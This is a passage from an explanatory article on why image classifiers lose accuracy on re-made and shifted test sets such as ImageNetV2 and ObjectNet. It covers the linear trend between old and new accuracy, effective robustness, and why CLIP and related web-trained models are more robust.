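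Wrong labels should be rare in ObjectNet because the workers who took the photographs chose the object first, though an unusual angle can still hide what the object is. Guo's volunteer judged the label wrong for 66% of a sample of ObjectNet photographs, but these came from ImageNet-Hard, which had kept only images that CLIP got wrong at every zoom level, so they are a poor guide to ObjectNet as a whole. Guo also noted that some may show an unrecognisable object rather than have a wrong label. On clear views of ObjectNet's objects, people did as well as on ImageNet while ResNet-50 did far worse, but nobody has shown this as carefully for the full, cluttered photographs.

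## Why does accuracy on the old test set predict accuracy on the new one?

Careful people lose almost no accuracy on ImageNetV2, while networks lose several percentage points even when any correct label counts. The networks' losses also follow a regular pattern. When Recht and colleagues plotted accuracy on each re-made test set against accuracy on the original, nearly all the classifiers lay close to a straight line.

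The usual theory of classifiers on changed data does not predict such a line. It only limits how far apart the two accuracies can be:

|acc(*D*) − acc(*D′*)| ≤ *d*(*D*, *D′*)

Here *d* measures how different the two distributions are. If *d* is 15 points, a classifier with 80% accuracy on the old photographs could score anywhere from 65% to 95% on the new ones. John Miller and colleagues point out in *Accuracy on the Line* that a limit of this kind gives a precise prediction only when the two accuracies are nearly equal. On the re-made test sets the two accuracies are far apart, but the new one can still be predicted from the old one.

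### Difficulty and skill

In 2018 Recht and colleagues sketched an explanation that divides pictures into easy and hard. Suppose every classifier has an error rate of *e* on easy pictures and 3*e* on hard ones, where *e* varies between classifiers. If 10% of the old test set is hard, the error rate there is 0.9*e* + 0.1 × 3*e* = 1.2*e*. If 40% of the new test set is hard, the error rate there is 0.6*e* + 0.4 × 3*e* = 1.8*e*. The new error rate is then 1.5 times the old one for every classifier, so they all lie on a line with a slope of 1.5 when new error is plotted against old.

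Their 2019 paper replaced the two kinds with a continuous scale. Each image has a difficulty *τ* and each classifier has a skill *s*. The chance that the classifier gets the image right is

Φ(*s* − *τ*)

where Φ is the distribution function of the standard normal curve. It turns any number into a probability. When skill equals difficulty the chance is 50%, when skill is one unit higher it is 84%, and when skill is one unit lower it is 16%.

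Suppose that difficulty in a test set follows a normal distribution with mean *μ* and variance *σ*². To find a classifier's accuracy, one has to average Φ(*s* − *τ*) over all the images. Φ(*s* − *τ*) is the probability that a standard normal random number *Z* is below *s* − *τ*, or in other words that *Z* + *τ* is below *s*. The sum *Z* + *τ* is itself normal, with mean *μ* and variance *σ*² + 1. Therefore

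accuracy = Φ((*s* − *μ*) / √(*σ*² + 1))

The probit scale undoes Φ. It replaces an accuracy by the number that Φ would turn into that accuracy, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. If *p* is a classifier's accuracy on this scale, then *p* = (*s* − *μ*)/√(*σ*² + 1). Writing this equation once for the old test set (with *μ*₁ and *σ*₁) and once for the new one (with *μ*₂ and *σ*₂), and eliminating *s*, gives

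*p*(new) = *u* × *p*(old) + *v*

*u* = √(*σ*₁² + 1) / √(*σ*₂² + 1)

*v* = (*μ*₁ − *μ*₂) / √(*σ*₂² + 1)

Neither *u* nor *v* depends on a classifier's skill, so all classifiers lie on one line. The slope *u* depends only on how widely difficulty varies in each test set, while *v* also depends on how much harder the new images are on average.

For example, suppose both variances are 1 and the new images are harder by 0.5. Then *u* = 1 and *v* = −0.5/√2 = −0.354. A classifier with 80% accuracy on the old set moves from 0.842 to 0.488 on the probit scale, which is an accuracy of about 69%. One with 60% accuracy moves from 0.253 to −0.100, or about 46%. The better classifier loses 11 points and the weaker one loses 14, although the images became harder by the same amount for both. A classifier at 95% would lose only 5 points.

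Converting the published accuracies to the probit scale shows how well this describes the real drops:

| New test set | Classifier | Drop in percentage points | Drop on the probit scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10.1 | PyramidNet with AutoAugment (best) | 2.9 | 0.45 |
| CIFAR-10.1 | Wide ResNet | 6.2 | 0.47 |
| CIFAR-10.1 | Random features (weakest) | 15.4 | 0.50 |
| ImageNetV2 | PNASNet (best) | 10.7 | 0.36 |
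| ImageNetV2 | ResNet-152 | 11.3 | 0.34 |
| ImageNetV2 | AlexNet | 12.5 | 0.31 |
| ImageNetV2 | Fisher vectors (weakest) | 6.2 | 0.24 |

On CIFAR-10, drops of 2.9 and 15.4 points are nearly the same size after adjusting for each classifier's starting accuracy. The strongest classifiers lost few points mainly because they started close to 100%, and they classified the new images only slightly better than the others did.

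A uniform rise in difficulty would widen the leads between good classifiers, which weakens one argument against overfitting. The argument is that overfitting should have shrunk these leads on the new test sets, but they grew. A little overfitting could therefore have occurred even with a slope slightly above 1. A uniform rise in difficulty that lowered AlexNet's accuracy from 56.5% to 44.0% would have lowered PNASNet's from 82.9% to 73.7%, but PNASNet scored 72.2%. The 1.5-point shortfall could mean that difficulty varies more in ImageNetV2 than in the old test set, or that later networks had overfitted slightly. Chance could also account for much of it, since each score on ImageNetV2 has a margin of error of about a point.

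Recht and colleagues stressed that they did not regard the difficulty model as the true explanation. They chose the normal curve because it simplifies the calculation, and nobody can observe an image's difficulty directly. *Understanding out-of-distribution accuracies through quantifying difficulty of test samples* (2022) tried to measure difficulty with a "confusion score" computed from the outputs of trained networks. Shifted test sets had higher scores on average, and networks made more errors on high-scoring images, so the paper identified the larger share of such images as a major source of the drop. The measurement is partly circular, because the score measures how much an image confuses networks, which is close to what it is meant to explain.

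The model also assumes that one number describes how hard an image is for every classifier. This assumption cannot extend to people, because in the experiment by Shankar and colleagues they mostly failed on different images from the networks.

### Why similar classifiers fall on a line

Mania and Sra (2020), in *Why do classifier accuracies show linear trends under distribution shift?*, derived an approximately linear relationship between accuracy on the old and new test sets without assuming anything about image difficulty. Their derivation requires that a better classifier correctly labels nearly all the images that a weaker one does, and that the new test set does not differ too much from the old one.

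Suppose three classifiers have accuracies of 60%, 70% and 80%, and each correctly classifies every image that the weaker ones do. Then all three are correct on 60% of the images, only the better two on another 10%, and only the best on a further 10%. These two groups of 10% are the classifiers' leads over each other, and their sizes change on a new test set. If both grow or shrink in the same proportion, the three classifiers lie exactly on a line when new accuracy is plotted against old accuracy.

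Mania and Sra then compared such groups of images in ImageNet and ImageNetV2, using 66 of the classifiers from the original study. No group grew by more than 38% or shrank by more than 31%, apart from a margin of less than a point, and most changed much less. In the worst case, two groups that each hold 10% of the images would become 13.8% and 6.9%. The middle classifier would then be 3.5 points off the line through the other two, or at most 5.5 points with the extra margin. A line that passes between the three points, instead of through two of them, would halve these distances.

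Real classifiers do not meet the first condition perfectly. In every pair of the 66, the weaker classifier was right where the stronger one was wrong on less than 9% of images, and in 76% of pairs on less than 5%. Mania and Sra calculated that if this share were 5%, the three classifiers would still be within about 4 points of a line.

Neither condition is enough alone. If the three classifiers made their errors independently, a shift no larger than the one between ImageNet and ImageNetV2 could change their accuracies to 64.6%, 57.3% and 82.6%, putting the middle one 16 points off the line. If the classifiers were perfectly ordered but the shift were unlimited, their accuracies could become 50%, 90% and 90%.

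This explains why the relationship is roughly linear, though the observed one is more exact. On the probit scale, no classifier was more than a point away from the line. Mania and Sra suggested that the excellent fit might be a coincidence, and found that two straight pieces on the ordinary percentage scale fitted about as well. A good probit fit is therefore poor evidence that difficulty follows a normal curve. The argument is also weaker for CIFAR-10, where some small groups of images more than doubled in size. It also doesn't explain why classifiers are so similar, which could be due to their training data, their designs or something else.

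### Effective robustness

A classifier can do well on new photographs because it is a better classifier or because it loses less accuracy than others of the same quality. A regular line between old and new accuracy makes it possible to tell these apart. Taori and colleagues illustrated the difference with one classifier that falls from 80% to 75% and another that falls from 90% to 76%. The second is more accurate on the new set, but the first is more robust.

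They defined effective robustness as

*ρ*(*f*) = acc_new(*f*) − *β*(acc_old(*f*))

where *β* is the new accuracy that the line through ordinary classifiers predicts from the old accuracy. With the straight-line fit of Recht and colleagues, a classifier with 75% on the old ImageNet set should score 1.11 × 75 − 20.2 = 63% on ImageNetV2. One that scores 67% has an effective robustness of about 4 points. It has still lost 8 points, but an ordinary classifier would have lost 12.

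A training method can raise effective robustness and still be useless if it lowers accuracy on both test sets. Taori and colleagues therefore also measured relative robustness, the change in accuracy on the new test set from applying the method to a given network. A useful method should improve both effective and relative robustness.

They applied these measures to 204 ImageNet models in 213 test conditions. The models included 78 standard networks, which were used to fit the trend line, 86 that used a method meant to increase robustness, and 30 trained on much more data. Seven of the conditions were natural shifts, made only of unaltered images: ImageNetV2, ObjectNet, ImageNet-A and four tests built from video frames. The others were artificial changes, such as added noise, simulated fog and adversarial perturbations.

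The line for standard networks accounted for almost all the variation in accuracy on ImageNetV2 and 95% of it on ObjectNet. Most methods for increasing robustness left networks close to the line. Effective robustness on ImageNetV2 had a correlation of only 0.24 with effective robustness to artificial corruptions and −0.05 with effective robustness to adversarial attacks. The main exception was training on much larger and more varied datasets, which gained a point or two on ImageNetV2 in the better cases and nothing in others.

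Taori and colleagues trained some networks on between half and one thirty-second of ImageNet's training images, and others on only 500, 250 or 125 of its classes. Accuracy changed a good deal, but effective robustness on ImageNetV2 did not.

Adversarial training has a more mixed record. It did not raise the CIFAR-10 model tested by Recht and colleagues above their line relating old and new accuracy, but it did help in the two video tests, which compare a network's accuracy on one frame with its accuracy on the worst of the surrounding frames. Adversarially trained networks had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points on the first test and 4.9 on the second. But these networks are less accurate on ordinary images, and the ResNet-50s among them were also less accurate on the worst frames than ResNet-50s trained without it, by an average of 8.5 points on the first test and 0.7 on the second.

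Taori and colleagues also tested models on ImageNet-R, a collection of paintings, sculptures and other renditions of 200 ImageNet classes. One adversarially trained network had an effective robustness of 22.7 points on it and beat its ordinary counterpart by 5.7 points. So the finding that robustness methods help little is well supported for new photographs, but not for every change in the images.

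Effective robustness also depends on which classifiers and which test set define the line. For a network trained on hundreds of millions of web images, the ImageNet validation set is not clearly the "old" kind of data. In *What Paired Evaluations Reveal Under Visual Perturbations*, Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026) still treat accuracy on unaltered images as a strong baseline for predicting robustness, but note that pre-training and the choice of reference data affect the relation.

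### How widely the line holds

The linear trends for ImageNetV2 and CIFAR-10.1 might have been peculiar to test sets that imitate older ones. *Accuracy on the Line* trained more than 3,000 classifiers on five datasets and tested them on many kinds of changed data. The table gives *R*², the share of the variation in new accuracy that a straight line on the probit scale accounts for.

| Old test set | New test set | Classifiers | *R*² |
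|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.1 | 1,060 | 0.995 |
| CIFAR-10 | CINIC-10 (same classes, pictures from ImageNet) | 949 | 0.991 |
| ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | 219 | 0.996 |
| Satellite images, 2002–2013 | Satellite images, 2016–2018, worst region | 162 | 0.984 |
| Rendered household objects (estimating pose) | Same objects, different lighting and texture | 39 | 0.975 |
| Wildlife cameras, networks pre-trained on ImageNet | Cameras in new places | 66 | 0.881 |
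| Wildlife cameras, networks trained from scratch | Cameras in new places | 63 | 0.536 |

Within a dataset, few changes moved a classifier off the line relating accuracy on the old test set to accuracy on the new one. On CIFAR-10, the researchers varied network size, stopped training early and used as little as 1% of the training images. Each change altered accuracy, but the classifiers stayed on the same line. Nearest neighbours and other older methods also fell on it.

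They also proposed a simple theory in which each of two classes is a cloud of points around its centre. The shift may move the centres closer together or farther apart by a factor *α*, widen the clouds by a factor *γ*, and push the centres in a random direction. For classifiers that separate the clouds with a flat boundary, the new accuracy on the probit scale is about *α*/*γ* times the old one. The random push has little effect because, in a space with thousands of dimensions, a random direction is almost at right angles to the direction a classifier relies on.

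The theory also indicates when the linear relationship between old and new accuracy should break down. An adversary who chooses the shift after seeing the classifiers can reduce some classifiers' accuracy much more than others'. A network pre-trained on data that reveal the direction of the shift can end up above the line. If the shift changes the shape of each class's distribution as well as its spread, classifiers that rely on different features will lose different amounts of accuracy.

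The researchers tested the last prediction by adding noise to the CIFAR-10 test pictures. Independent noise in every pixel gave an *R*² of only 0.44, while noise with the same pattern of variation as the pictures gave 0.93. This fits the theory, but the test covered only two kinds of noise, and the theory simplifies photographs to round clouds of points.

In another experiment, they used networks trained only on ImageNet to label CIFAR-10 pictures, restricting the choice to the matching classes. These networks had not trained on CIFAR-10, so their training did not favour its old test set. Their accuracies formed a different line, with a smaller drop from the old set to the re-made CIFAR-10.2. After further training on CIFAR-10, such networks fell on the original line. Part of the drop therefore seems to come from training on CIFAR-10's own pictures, and part from the new pictures being harder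 for current methods.

### Estimating accuracy without labels

Someone who wants to use a classifier in a new setting often has plenty of new pictures but no labels, and so cannot measure its accuracy. *Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022), by Christina Baek and colleagues, offers a way to estimate accuracy from how often networks agree. Two networks agree on a picture if they give it the same label, whether or not that label is right, so agreement can be measured without knowing the correct answers.

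Where accuracy on the new pictures lies on a line, Baek and colleagues found that agreement between pairs of networks does too, with nearly the same slope and height. One can therefore fit the line to agreement and use it for accuracy. Suppose that several pairs of networks give the line

*p*(new agreement) = 0.9 × *p*(old agreement) − 0.3

on the probit scale. A network with 85% accuracy on the old test set is at 1.036, so its predicted position on the new pictures is 0.9 × 1.036 − 0.3 = 0.633, which is an accuracy of about 74%.

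The method relies on the two lines coinciding, and checking this for a new set of pictures requires labelling some of them. Networks that made the same mistakes on the new pictures would often agree even when they were wrong, and ImageNet networks are known to share many errors.

### Where the line fails

Accuracy on the old test set predicts accuracy on the new one poorly for Camelyon17, one of the clearest exceptions in *Accuracy on the Line*. Classifiers have to decide whether a patch of tissue contains a tumour, and the new test set comes from a hospital that contributed no training images. Hospitals stain and scan tissue differently. Networks with 95% accuracy on the old test set scored anywhere from about 50%, which is chance, to 95% at the new hospital. The spread remained after averaging over ten training runs of each network and after pre-training on ImageNet, but strong random alterations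 of the training images reduced it. One possible cause is that many patches come from the same slides and look alike, so the test set contains fewer independent cases than patches.

Some accurate networks did well at Camelyon17's new hospital. But in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022) found cases on several real datasets in which higher accuracy on the old test set went with lower accuracy on the new one. This can happen when a feature that helps on the old data is misleading on the new data. For example, a network that recognises cows by the grass around them loses accuracy when the new pictures show cows on beaches. The best classifier for the new pictures may then have to be less accurate on the old ones than a classifier that relies on the grass.

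Teney and colleagues also explained how researchers could have missed this. Many studies of changed data keep only the version of each model that scores highest on the old data. If the versions that do best on the new data score lower on the old, researchers discard them before testing them on the new data.

Mislabelled or otherwise noisy data can have a similar effect. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) showed that noise combined with nuisance features, which carry no real information about the class, is sufficient to reverse the relation. A classifier that fits noisy training examples may use nuisance features to tell them apart. This adds little error while those features stay as they were in training, but a lot when they change. For linear classifiers, the paper proves a minimum error on the new data in that case. ImageNet's labels contain many errors, yet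 the accuracies of networks trained on it still fall on a line on ImageNetV2, so noise alone does not seem to be enough.

These exceptions suggest another way to interpret the line. In *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) derived conditions under which a new test set can reveal that a classifier relies on spurious correlations, links such as the one between cows and grass that hold in some data but not in others. When these conditions hold, accuracy on the old and new test sets should not have a strong positive relation. Most of the widely used benchmarks they examined do show such a relation. They concluded that these benchmarks are poor tests of whether classifiers avoid spurious correlations, and that the success of ordinary training on them is weak evidence that it avoids them.

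If this argument is right, we would expect the line for ImageNetV2. Its pictures come from Flickr, like the old ones, so cows are presumably on grass in both sets, and a network that relies on grass does well on both. The line for ObjectNet is harder to explain. Barbu and colleagues randomised its backgrounds to break such links, yet standard networks lie close to a line there as well. Perhaps networks of that period all relied on backgrounds to a similar degree, and so would lose accuracy together and keep their order. The line on ObjectNet therefore doesn't rule out that every network on it relies heavily on shortcuts.

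The overall trend line can also hide groups of images that behave differently. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used a program to search new test sets for images on which classifiers with higher accuracy on the old test set do worse. They found such subsets in widely used benchmarks, some containing more than half of the test images. The images in a subset shared a theme, which is hard to attribute to chance, although a search like this can also pick out images on which better classifiers happened to fail, much as the filter for ImageNet-A picked out ResNet-50's errors. Someone whose own images resembled such a subset would get the worse classifier by choosing the one with the higher benchmark score.

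## What raised scores on these test sets, and where do current models stand?

Standard ImageNet networks, and most methods meant to make them more robust, stayed close to the line that relates accuracy on the original test set to accuracy on the new one. Training on far more photographs, collected from the web with their accompanying text, produced the first large gains.

### A billion Instagram photographs

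Researchers at Facebook trained several ResNeXt networks, relatives of ResNet, on about a billion Instagram photographs. They used hashtags as rough labels and then continued the training on ImageNet. Orhan (2019), in *Robustness properties of Facebook's ResNeXt WSL models*, compared these networks with one of the same design that had trained only on ImageNet. These are top-1 accuracies in per cent:

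| Network | Training data | ImageNet | ImageNet-A |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNeXt-101, standard width | ImageNet only | 79.3 | 10.2 |
| ResNeXt-101, standard width | Instagram, then ImageNet | 82.2 | 45.4 |
| ResNeXt-101, 2 times as wide | Instagram, then ImageNet | 84.2 | 53.1 |
| ResNeXt-101, 4 times as wide | Instagram, then ImageNet | 85.1 | 58.1 |
| ResNeXt-101, 6 times as wide | Instagram, then ImageNet | 85.4 | 61.0 |

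The first two networks share a design, so their scores differ because of the training data. Accuracy rose by 3 points on ImageNet and by 35 on ImageNet-A. Much of that contrast comes from how ImageNet-A was filtered, which makes scores rise steeply for any network that improves on ResNet-50. Taori and colleagues found that extra data raised effective robustness on ImageNetV2 by a point or two at most.

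The extra data also made the networks less overconfident on ImageNet-A. For the standard-width network, Orhan found that the typical gap between confidence and accuracy fell from 54.5 to 26.8 points.

Other weaknesses remained. Orhan tested the networks on pictures that combine the outline of one object with the surface texture of another, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. People classify these pictures by outline 95.9% of the time, compared with 25.9% for the ImageNet network and 39.1% for the Instagram network of the same design. The Instagram network still classified 34.4% of images correctly under a ten-step adversarial attack, but only 0.1% under a 50-step attack.

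### How CLIP classifies a photograph

In 2021 OpenAI released the zero-shot classifier CLIP, which had learned from 400 million images and the text that accompanied them on the web.

CLIP has two networks. One turns an image into a list of numbers, and the other turns text into a list of the same length. The similarity of an image and a text is the cosine of the angle between their lists, treated as directions in space. It is 1 if the lists point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. CLIP is trained on batches of captioned images by contrastive training, which adjusts both networks so that each image is more similar to its own caption than to the other captions in the batch.

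To classify a photograph, a user puts each class name into a template, such as "a photo of a tabby cat". If *x* is the image's list and *t*ₖ is the text list for class *k*, then

probability of class *y* = exp(cos(*x*, *t*ᵧ)/*γ*) / sum over all classes *k* of exp(cos(*x*, *t*ₖ)/*γ*)

The number *γ* is learned in training and controls how much small differences in similarity affect the probabilities. If *γ* is 0.01 and a photograph has a similarity of 0.28 with "tabby cat", 0.25 with "red fox" and 0.20 with "fire engine", the probabilities are 95.2%, 4.7% and 0.03%. The three text lists replace the last layer of an ordinary classifier, which would have to be trained on labelled photographs of each class.

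On OpenAI's *CLIP* page, the company compared its largest CLIP model with a ResNet-101 that had the same accuracy on ImageNet. These are top-1 accuracies in per cent, with the difference in percentage points:

| Test set | ResNet-101 | CLIP | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 76.2 | 76.2 | 0 |
| ImageNetV2 | 64.3 | 70.1 | 5.8 |
| ObjectNet | 32.6 | 72.3 | 39.7 |
| ImageNet-R (paintings and other renditions) | 37.7 | 88.9 | 51.2 |
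| ImageNet-A | 2.7 | 77.1 | 74.4 |

The line that Recht and colleagues fitted predicts 64.4% accuracy on ImageNetV2 for a model with 76.2% on ImageNet, which both ResNet-101 and CLIP scored. ResNet-101's accuracy on ImageNetV2 was almost exactly as predicted. CLIP's was nearly 6 points higher than predicted, a difference called effective robustness. CLIP still lost 6.1 points between the two sets, about half as much as ResNet-101.

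The ImageNet-A difference exaggerates CLIP's advantage, because ResNet-101 shares many of ResNet-50's errors. The ObjectNet result is more informative. OpenAI let CLIP choose among ObjectNet's own class names, which ordinary ImageNet classifiers cannot do, but this accounts for only about 2 points of its 40-point lead.

A classifier with a smaller drop is not always more accurate. A smaller CLIP model, ViT-B/16, scores 66.7% on ImageNet and 60.9% on ImageNetV2, a loss of 6 points. ResNet-50 loses 13 points but is more accurate on ImageNetV2, at 63.3%. *Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models* (2024) found the same pattern across CLIP models. All of them had higher effective robustness than standard models on seven natural shifts, and they improved on the standard models' accuracy on all of these shifts except ImageNetV2. Outside the natural shifts, CLIP generally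 did not improve robustness.

### Why CLIP was more robust

CLIP differed from earlier classifiers in several ways, so researchers could not tell from its scores alone which differences had helped. Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) tested five possible causes in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*: the number of training images, the kind of training images, learning from text, the use of text templates in classification, and contrastive training. OpenAI had already found that the network's design and size made little difference to robustness.

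They ruled out the number of images as the explanation because, in earlier work, networks trained on part of a dataset had stayed on the same line.

ImageNet-Captions, a dataset built to test the effect of text, pairs 463,622 labeled images from ImageNet's training set with the titles, descriptions and tags that the photographers had written on Flickr. For example, an image labeled "drake" had the title "Reflected Duck" and tags such as "lake" and "bird". The text included the class name for 94% of the images.

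Fang and colleagues then trained two ResNet-50 image networks on the same photographs, one learning from captions, as CLIP does, and the other from class labels. Both fell roughly on the line for ImageNet models, well below OpenAI's CLIP models, which suggests that learning from text does not by itself make a network robust.

Training on captions instead of labels also lowered ImageNet accuracy, from 48.7% to 31.5%. Replacing the captions with templates containing only the class name raised accuracy to 50.5% but did not improve robustness. The researchers also started from OpenAI's text network, already trained on all 400 million captions, and trained a new image network alongside it on ImageNet-Captions. This raised accuracy but not effective robustness.

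In a second experiment, Fang and colleagues removed most of the text from YFCC-15M, a dataset of almost 15 million captioned Flickr photographs on which CLIP does become more robust. They started with a network trained on the images alone, using a contrastive method that matches altered copies of the same picture. They then trained it to classify the 1.7 million photographs whose captions contained the name of exactly one ImageNet class, using that name as the label. This network scored 35.7% on ImageNet and averaged 18.8% on the shifted test sets. CLIP, trained on every image and caption, scored 37.9% and 19.9%. Both were above the line for ImageNet models by similar amounts.

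Contrastive training on ImageNet's own images produced little or no effective robustness, which left the kind of photographs used for training as its main cause. Text helped indirectly, because photographs that already have captions are much easier to collect in large numbers than photographs that someone has to label.

The first results with templates were misleading, because some wordings increased effective robustness only by lowering CLIP's accuracy on ImageNet. Mixing in random guesses would have had the same effect. Using the largest CLIP model's answers for half the images and guessing on the rest would give an accuracy of about 38% on ImageNet and 35% on ImageNetV2. An ordinary classifier with 38% on ImageNet would score about 27% on ImageNetV2, judging by the older Fisher-vector models. The mixture would have an effective robustness of about 8 points, more than CLIP's own, although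 it is a much worse classifier.

These experiments are well controlled, but the models in them are weak. None of the YFCC models reached 40% accuracy on ImageNet, and the ImageNet-Captions set is almost a thousand times smaller than CLIP's, so text might still matter at a larger scale. Nobody outside OpenAI could repeat the experiment on CLIP's own images, because the company has not released them. *Interpreting CLIP* (2023) agrees with the main result, finding that CLIP models trained on ImageNet-Captions were not robust to the usual shifts from ImageNet.

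Fang and colleagues describe the better training images as more diverse. Their experiments show that the source of the photographs matters, but do not identify which property of the source is responsible. Web photographs could help because they include more backgrounds, viewpoints or styles, or more pictures that resemble the new test sets.

### Fine-tuning and weight averaging

Fine-tuning, which is further training on a task's labelled images, usually makes a model more accurate on that task, but it also removes some of CLIP's robustness. When OpenAI fitted a new last layer to CLIP with ImageNet's labels, accuracy rose 9.2 points on ImageNet but fell slightly on average across the shifted test sets. Anders Andreassen and colleagues then tracked networks during fine-tuning and found that effective robustness fell almost steadily. *Interpreting CLIP* found that fine-tuned CLIP models were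 less robust than zero-shot ones but still clearly more robust than models trained only on ImageNet.

This may partly explain the small gains on ImageNetV2 for networks pre-trained on Instagram, since Facebook fine-tuned all of them on ImageNet.

Mitchell Wortsman and colleagues proposed a simple repair in 2021. They kept the model's parameters from before fine-tuning and averaged them with the parameters afterwards:

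averaged parameters = (1 − *α*) × old parameters + *α* × fine-tuned parameters

With *α* = 0 the result is the zero-shot model, and with *α* = 1 it is the fine-tuned one. Averaging two separately trained networks would normally give a network that performs badly, because their parameters don't correspond to each other. Averaging works here because fine-tuning starts from the zero-shot model's parameters and changes them only a little. The averaged model is a single network, so it needs no more computation than either of the two.

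For the largest CLIP model, they reported these accuracies, here rounded to whole per cent:

| Version of CLIP | ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | ImageNet-A | ObjectNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 76 | 70 | 77 | 70 |
| Fine-tuned | 86 | 77 | 65 | 63 |
| Averaged | 87 | 80 | 80 | 71 |

Fine-tuning lowered accuracy by 12 points on ImageNet-A and 7 on ObjectNet. The averaged model recovered these losses and kept the gain on ImageNet, but it kept only part of the zero-shot model's effective robustness on ImageNetV2. Extending the line of Recht and colleagues slightly beyond the models it was fitted to gives an effective robustness of about 6 points for the zero-shot model, 1 for the fine-tuned model and 3 for the averaged one. The averaged model was the most accurate of the three on every test set in the table, which matters more than effective robustness to someone who wants to use it.

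### Which old test set is the right baseline?

Effective robustness takes ImageNet as the old test set for every model, but for CLIP ImageNet is itself somewhat unfamiliar. Zhouxing Shi and colleagues argued in 2023 that a fair comparison needs a test set from each model's own kind of training data. Instead of predicting new accuracy from ImageNet accuracy alone, they used two old test sets, such as ImageNet and a set of captioned web images of the kind that CLIP-like models learn from. On the probit scale, the prediction becomes

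*p*(new) = *a* × *p*(ImageNet) + *b* × *p*(web images) + *c*

where *a*, *b* and *c* are fitted to many models. A model is then robust only if it does better on new images than its accuracy on both old sets predicts. By this measure, the advantage of zero-shot models over ImageNet models shrank considerably.

The result changes the explanation for CLIP's accuracy on ObjectNet, though not the accuracy itself. On this account, the gain comes from doing well on a broader range of familiar images rather than from losing less accuracy on unfamiliar ones. The measure also requires a test set that represents a model's training data, which is difficult when the developer keeps the data private. *Interpreting CLIP* acknowledges this work but keeps ImageNet as the starting point, on the grounds that most zero-shot CLIP models are clearly more robust than other models to shifts from ImageNet.

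### When test images are on the web

Recht and colleagues checked CIFAR-10.1 and ImageNetV2 for near-duplicates of the older images, but a model trained on hundreds of millions of web images may have been trained on the test photographs themselves. The ImageNetV2 images come from Flickr, where they appeared with titles and tags, and many ImageNet-A images come from Flickr or iNaturalist. The test sets have also been available for download since their release.

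If a model has memorised a share *q* of the test images and has accuracy *a* on the others, its score is

score = *a* + *q* × (1 − *a*)

A model with a true accuracy of 70% would score 70.9% if it had memorised 3% of the test images. To get from ResNet-101's scores to CLIP's through leaked test images alone, a model would need to have memorised about 16% of ImageNetV2, 59% of ObjectNet and 76% of ImageNet-A.

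OpenAI looked for duplicates between CLIP's training data and 35 datasets. In the median dataset, about 2% of the test images had a duplicate, and the effect on accuracy was rarely more than 0.1 points. *Multimodal Deep Learning* (2023) cautions that outsiders must rely on OpenAI's own analysis because the training data are not public. But the overlap would have to be many times larger than OpenAI found to explain the gains. ObjectNet is the least likely to have leaked before its 2019 release because its photographs were new, and its red border helps reveal later leaks.

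A training set that contains thousands of pencil sketches makes a test of sketches easier, even if it includes none of the test pictures. Prasanna Mayilvahanan and colleagues tested this in 2023 with LAION, a public collection of captioned web images. For each test image, they measured its similarity to the closest ImageNet training image and removed every LAION image that was more similar than that. They then trained CLIP on the remaining images, which were no closer to the test images than ImageNet's were.

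Accuracy fell on some of the test sets but stayed high overall, so close resemblance between training and test images explains some, but not most, of CLIP's gains. The researchers also found a subset of 100 million LAION images, a quarter of the original, on which a trained model matched the accuracy of one trained on the full collection. They measured similarity with the features of a CLIP network, so they may have left in images that resemble the test set in ways those features don't capture.

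In a follow-up published in 2024, the group removed whole styles of image from the training data instead of close matches to test images. CLIP models trained only on ordinary photographs did much worse on paintings and sketches than models whose training data included such pictures. The large gain on ImageNet-R in OpenAI's table may therefore come mainly from training on many renditions. This concern applies less to ImageNetV2 and ObjectNet, which consist of ordinary photographs.

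### CounterAnimal

ImageNet-A consists of images that a network trained on ImageNet misclassified, so it may miss the shortcuts that models learn from web images. In 2024 Qizhou Wang and colleagues built CounterAnimal to look for such shortcuts in CLIP. They grouped iNaturalist photographs of each animal species by background and kept two groups per species, one that a CLIP model classified well and one that it classified badly. That model recognised about 98% of polar bears on snow but only about 71% of those on grass.

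CLIP models with other designs and training data also lost accuracy on the second group, while networks trained on ImageNet lost much less. Among CLIP models, larger ones and those trained on more carefully selected data lost less. Wang and colleagues also used a theoretical model to argue that contrastive training on captions gives no extra protection against misleading backgrounds. If most pictures with captions that mention polar bears contain snow, training rewards a model for using the snow to match images to captions.

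The comparison with ImageNet networks has the same weakness as those based on ImageNet-A and ImageNet-Hard, because the researchers used a CLIP model's mistakes to choose the backgrounds. It therefore does not show that ImageNet networks depend less on backgrounds in general. The drop across many CLIP models is more informative, because the researchers did not use most of these models to choose the photographs. It shows that the models share a dependence on certain backgrounds that their high scores on older test sets had not revealed.

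### Adapting a model to each test image

Some methods raise CLIP's scores without any new training data. Test-time adaptation adjusts a finished model, or its answers, using the unlabelled images it receives in use. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *What Drives Test-Time Adaptation for CLIP?*, compared more than 20 such methods on the small ViT-B/16 model. These are some of their accuracies in per cent:

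| Method | ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | ImageNet-A |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 66.7 | 60.9 | 47.9 |
| TPS (shifts each class's text list) | 70.3 | 64.0 | 58.4 |
| DoTA (keeps running statistics for each class) | 70.7 | 63.7 | 58.4 |
| ZERO (votes among altered copies of the image) | 68.9 | 63.3 | 56.1 |

Adaptation raised accuracy by up to 10.6 points on ImageNet-A, but did not reduce the drop from ImageNet to ImageNetV2, which was 5.9 points without adaptation and 6.3 with TPS. ZERO obtained most of the gain on ImageNet-A without changing any parameters. Huang and colleagues concluded that the number and quality of altered copies mattered more than how extensively a method updated the model. For one method, going from 1 update step to 20 raised accuracy from 52.0% to 56.1% but took about 15 times as long. Plain random crops were sometimes as useful as more elaborate alterations. This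 agrees with Taesiri and colleagues' finding that a network can recognise many ImageNet-A objects when it is given the right part of the picture.

### Scores of models from 2025

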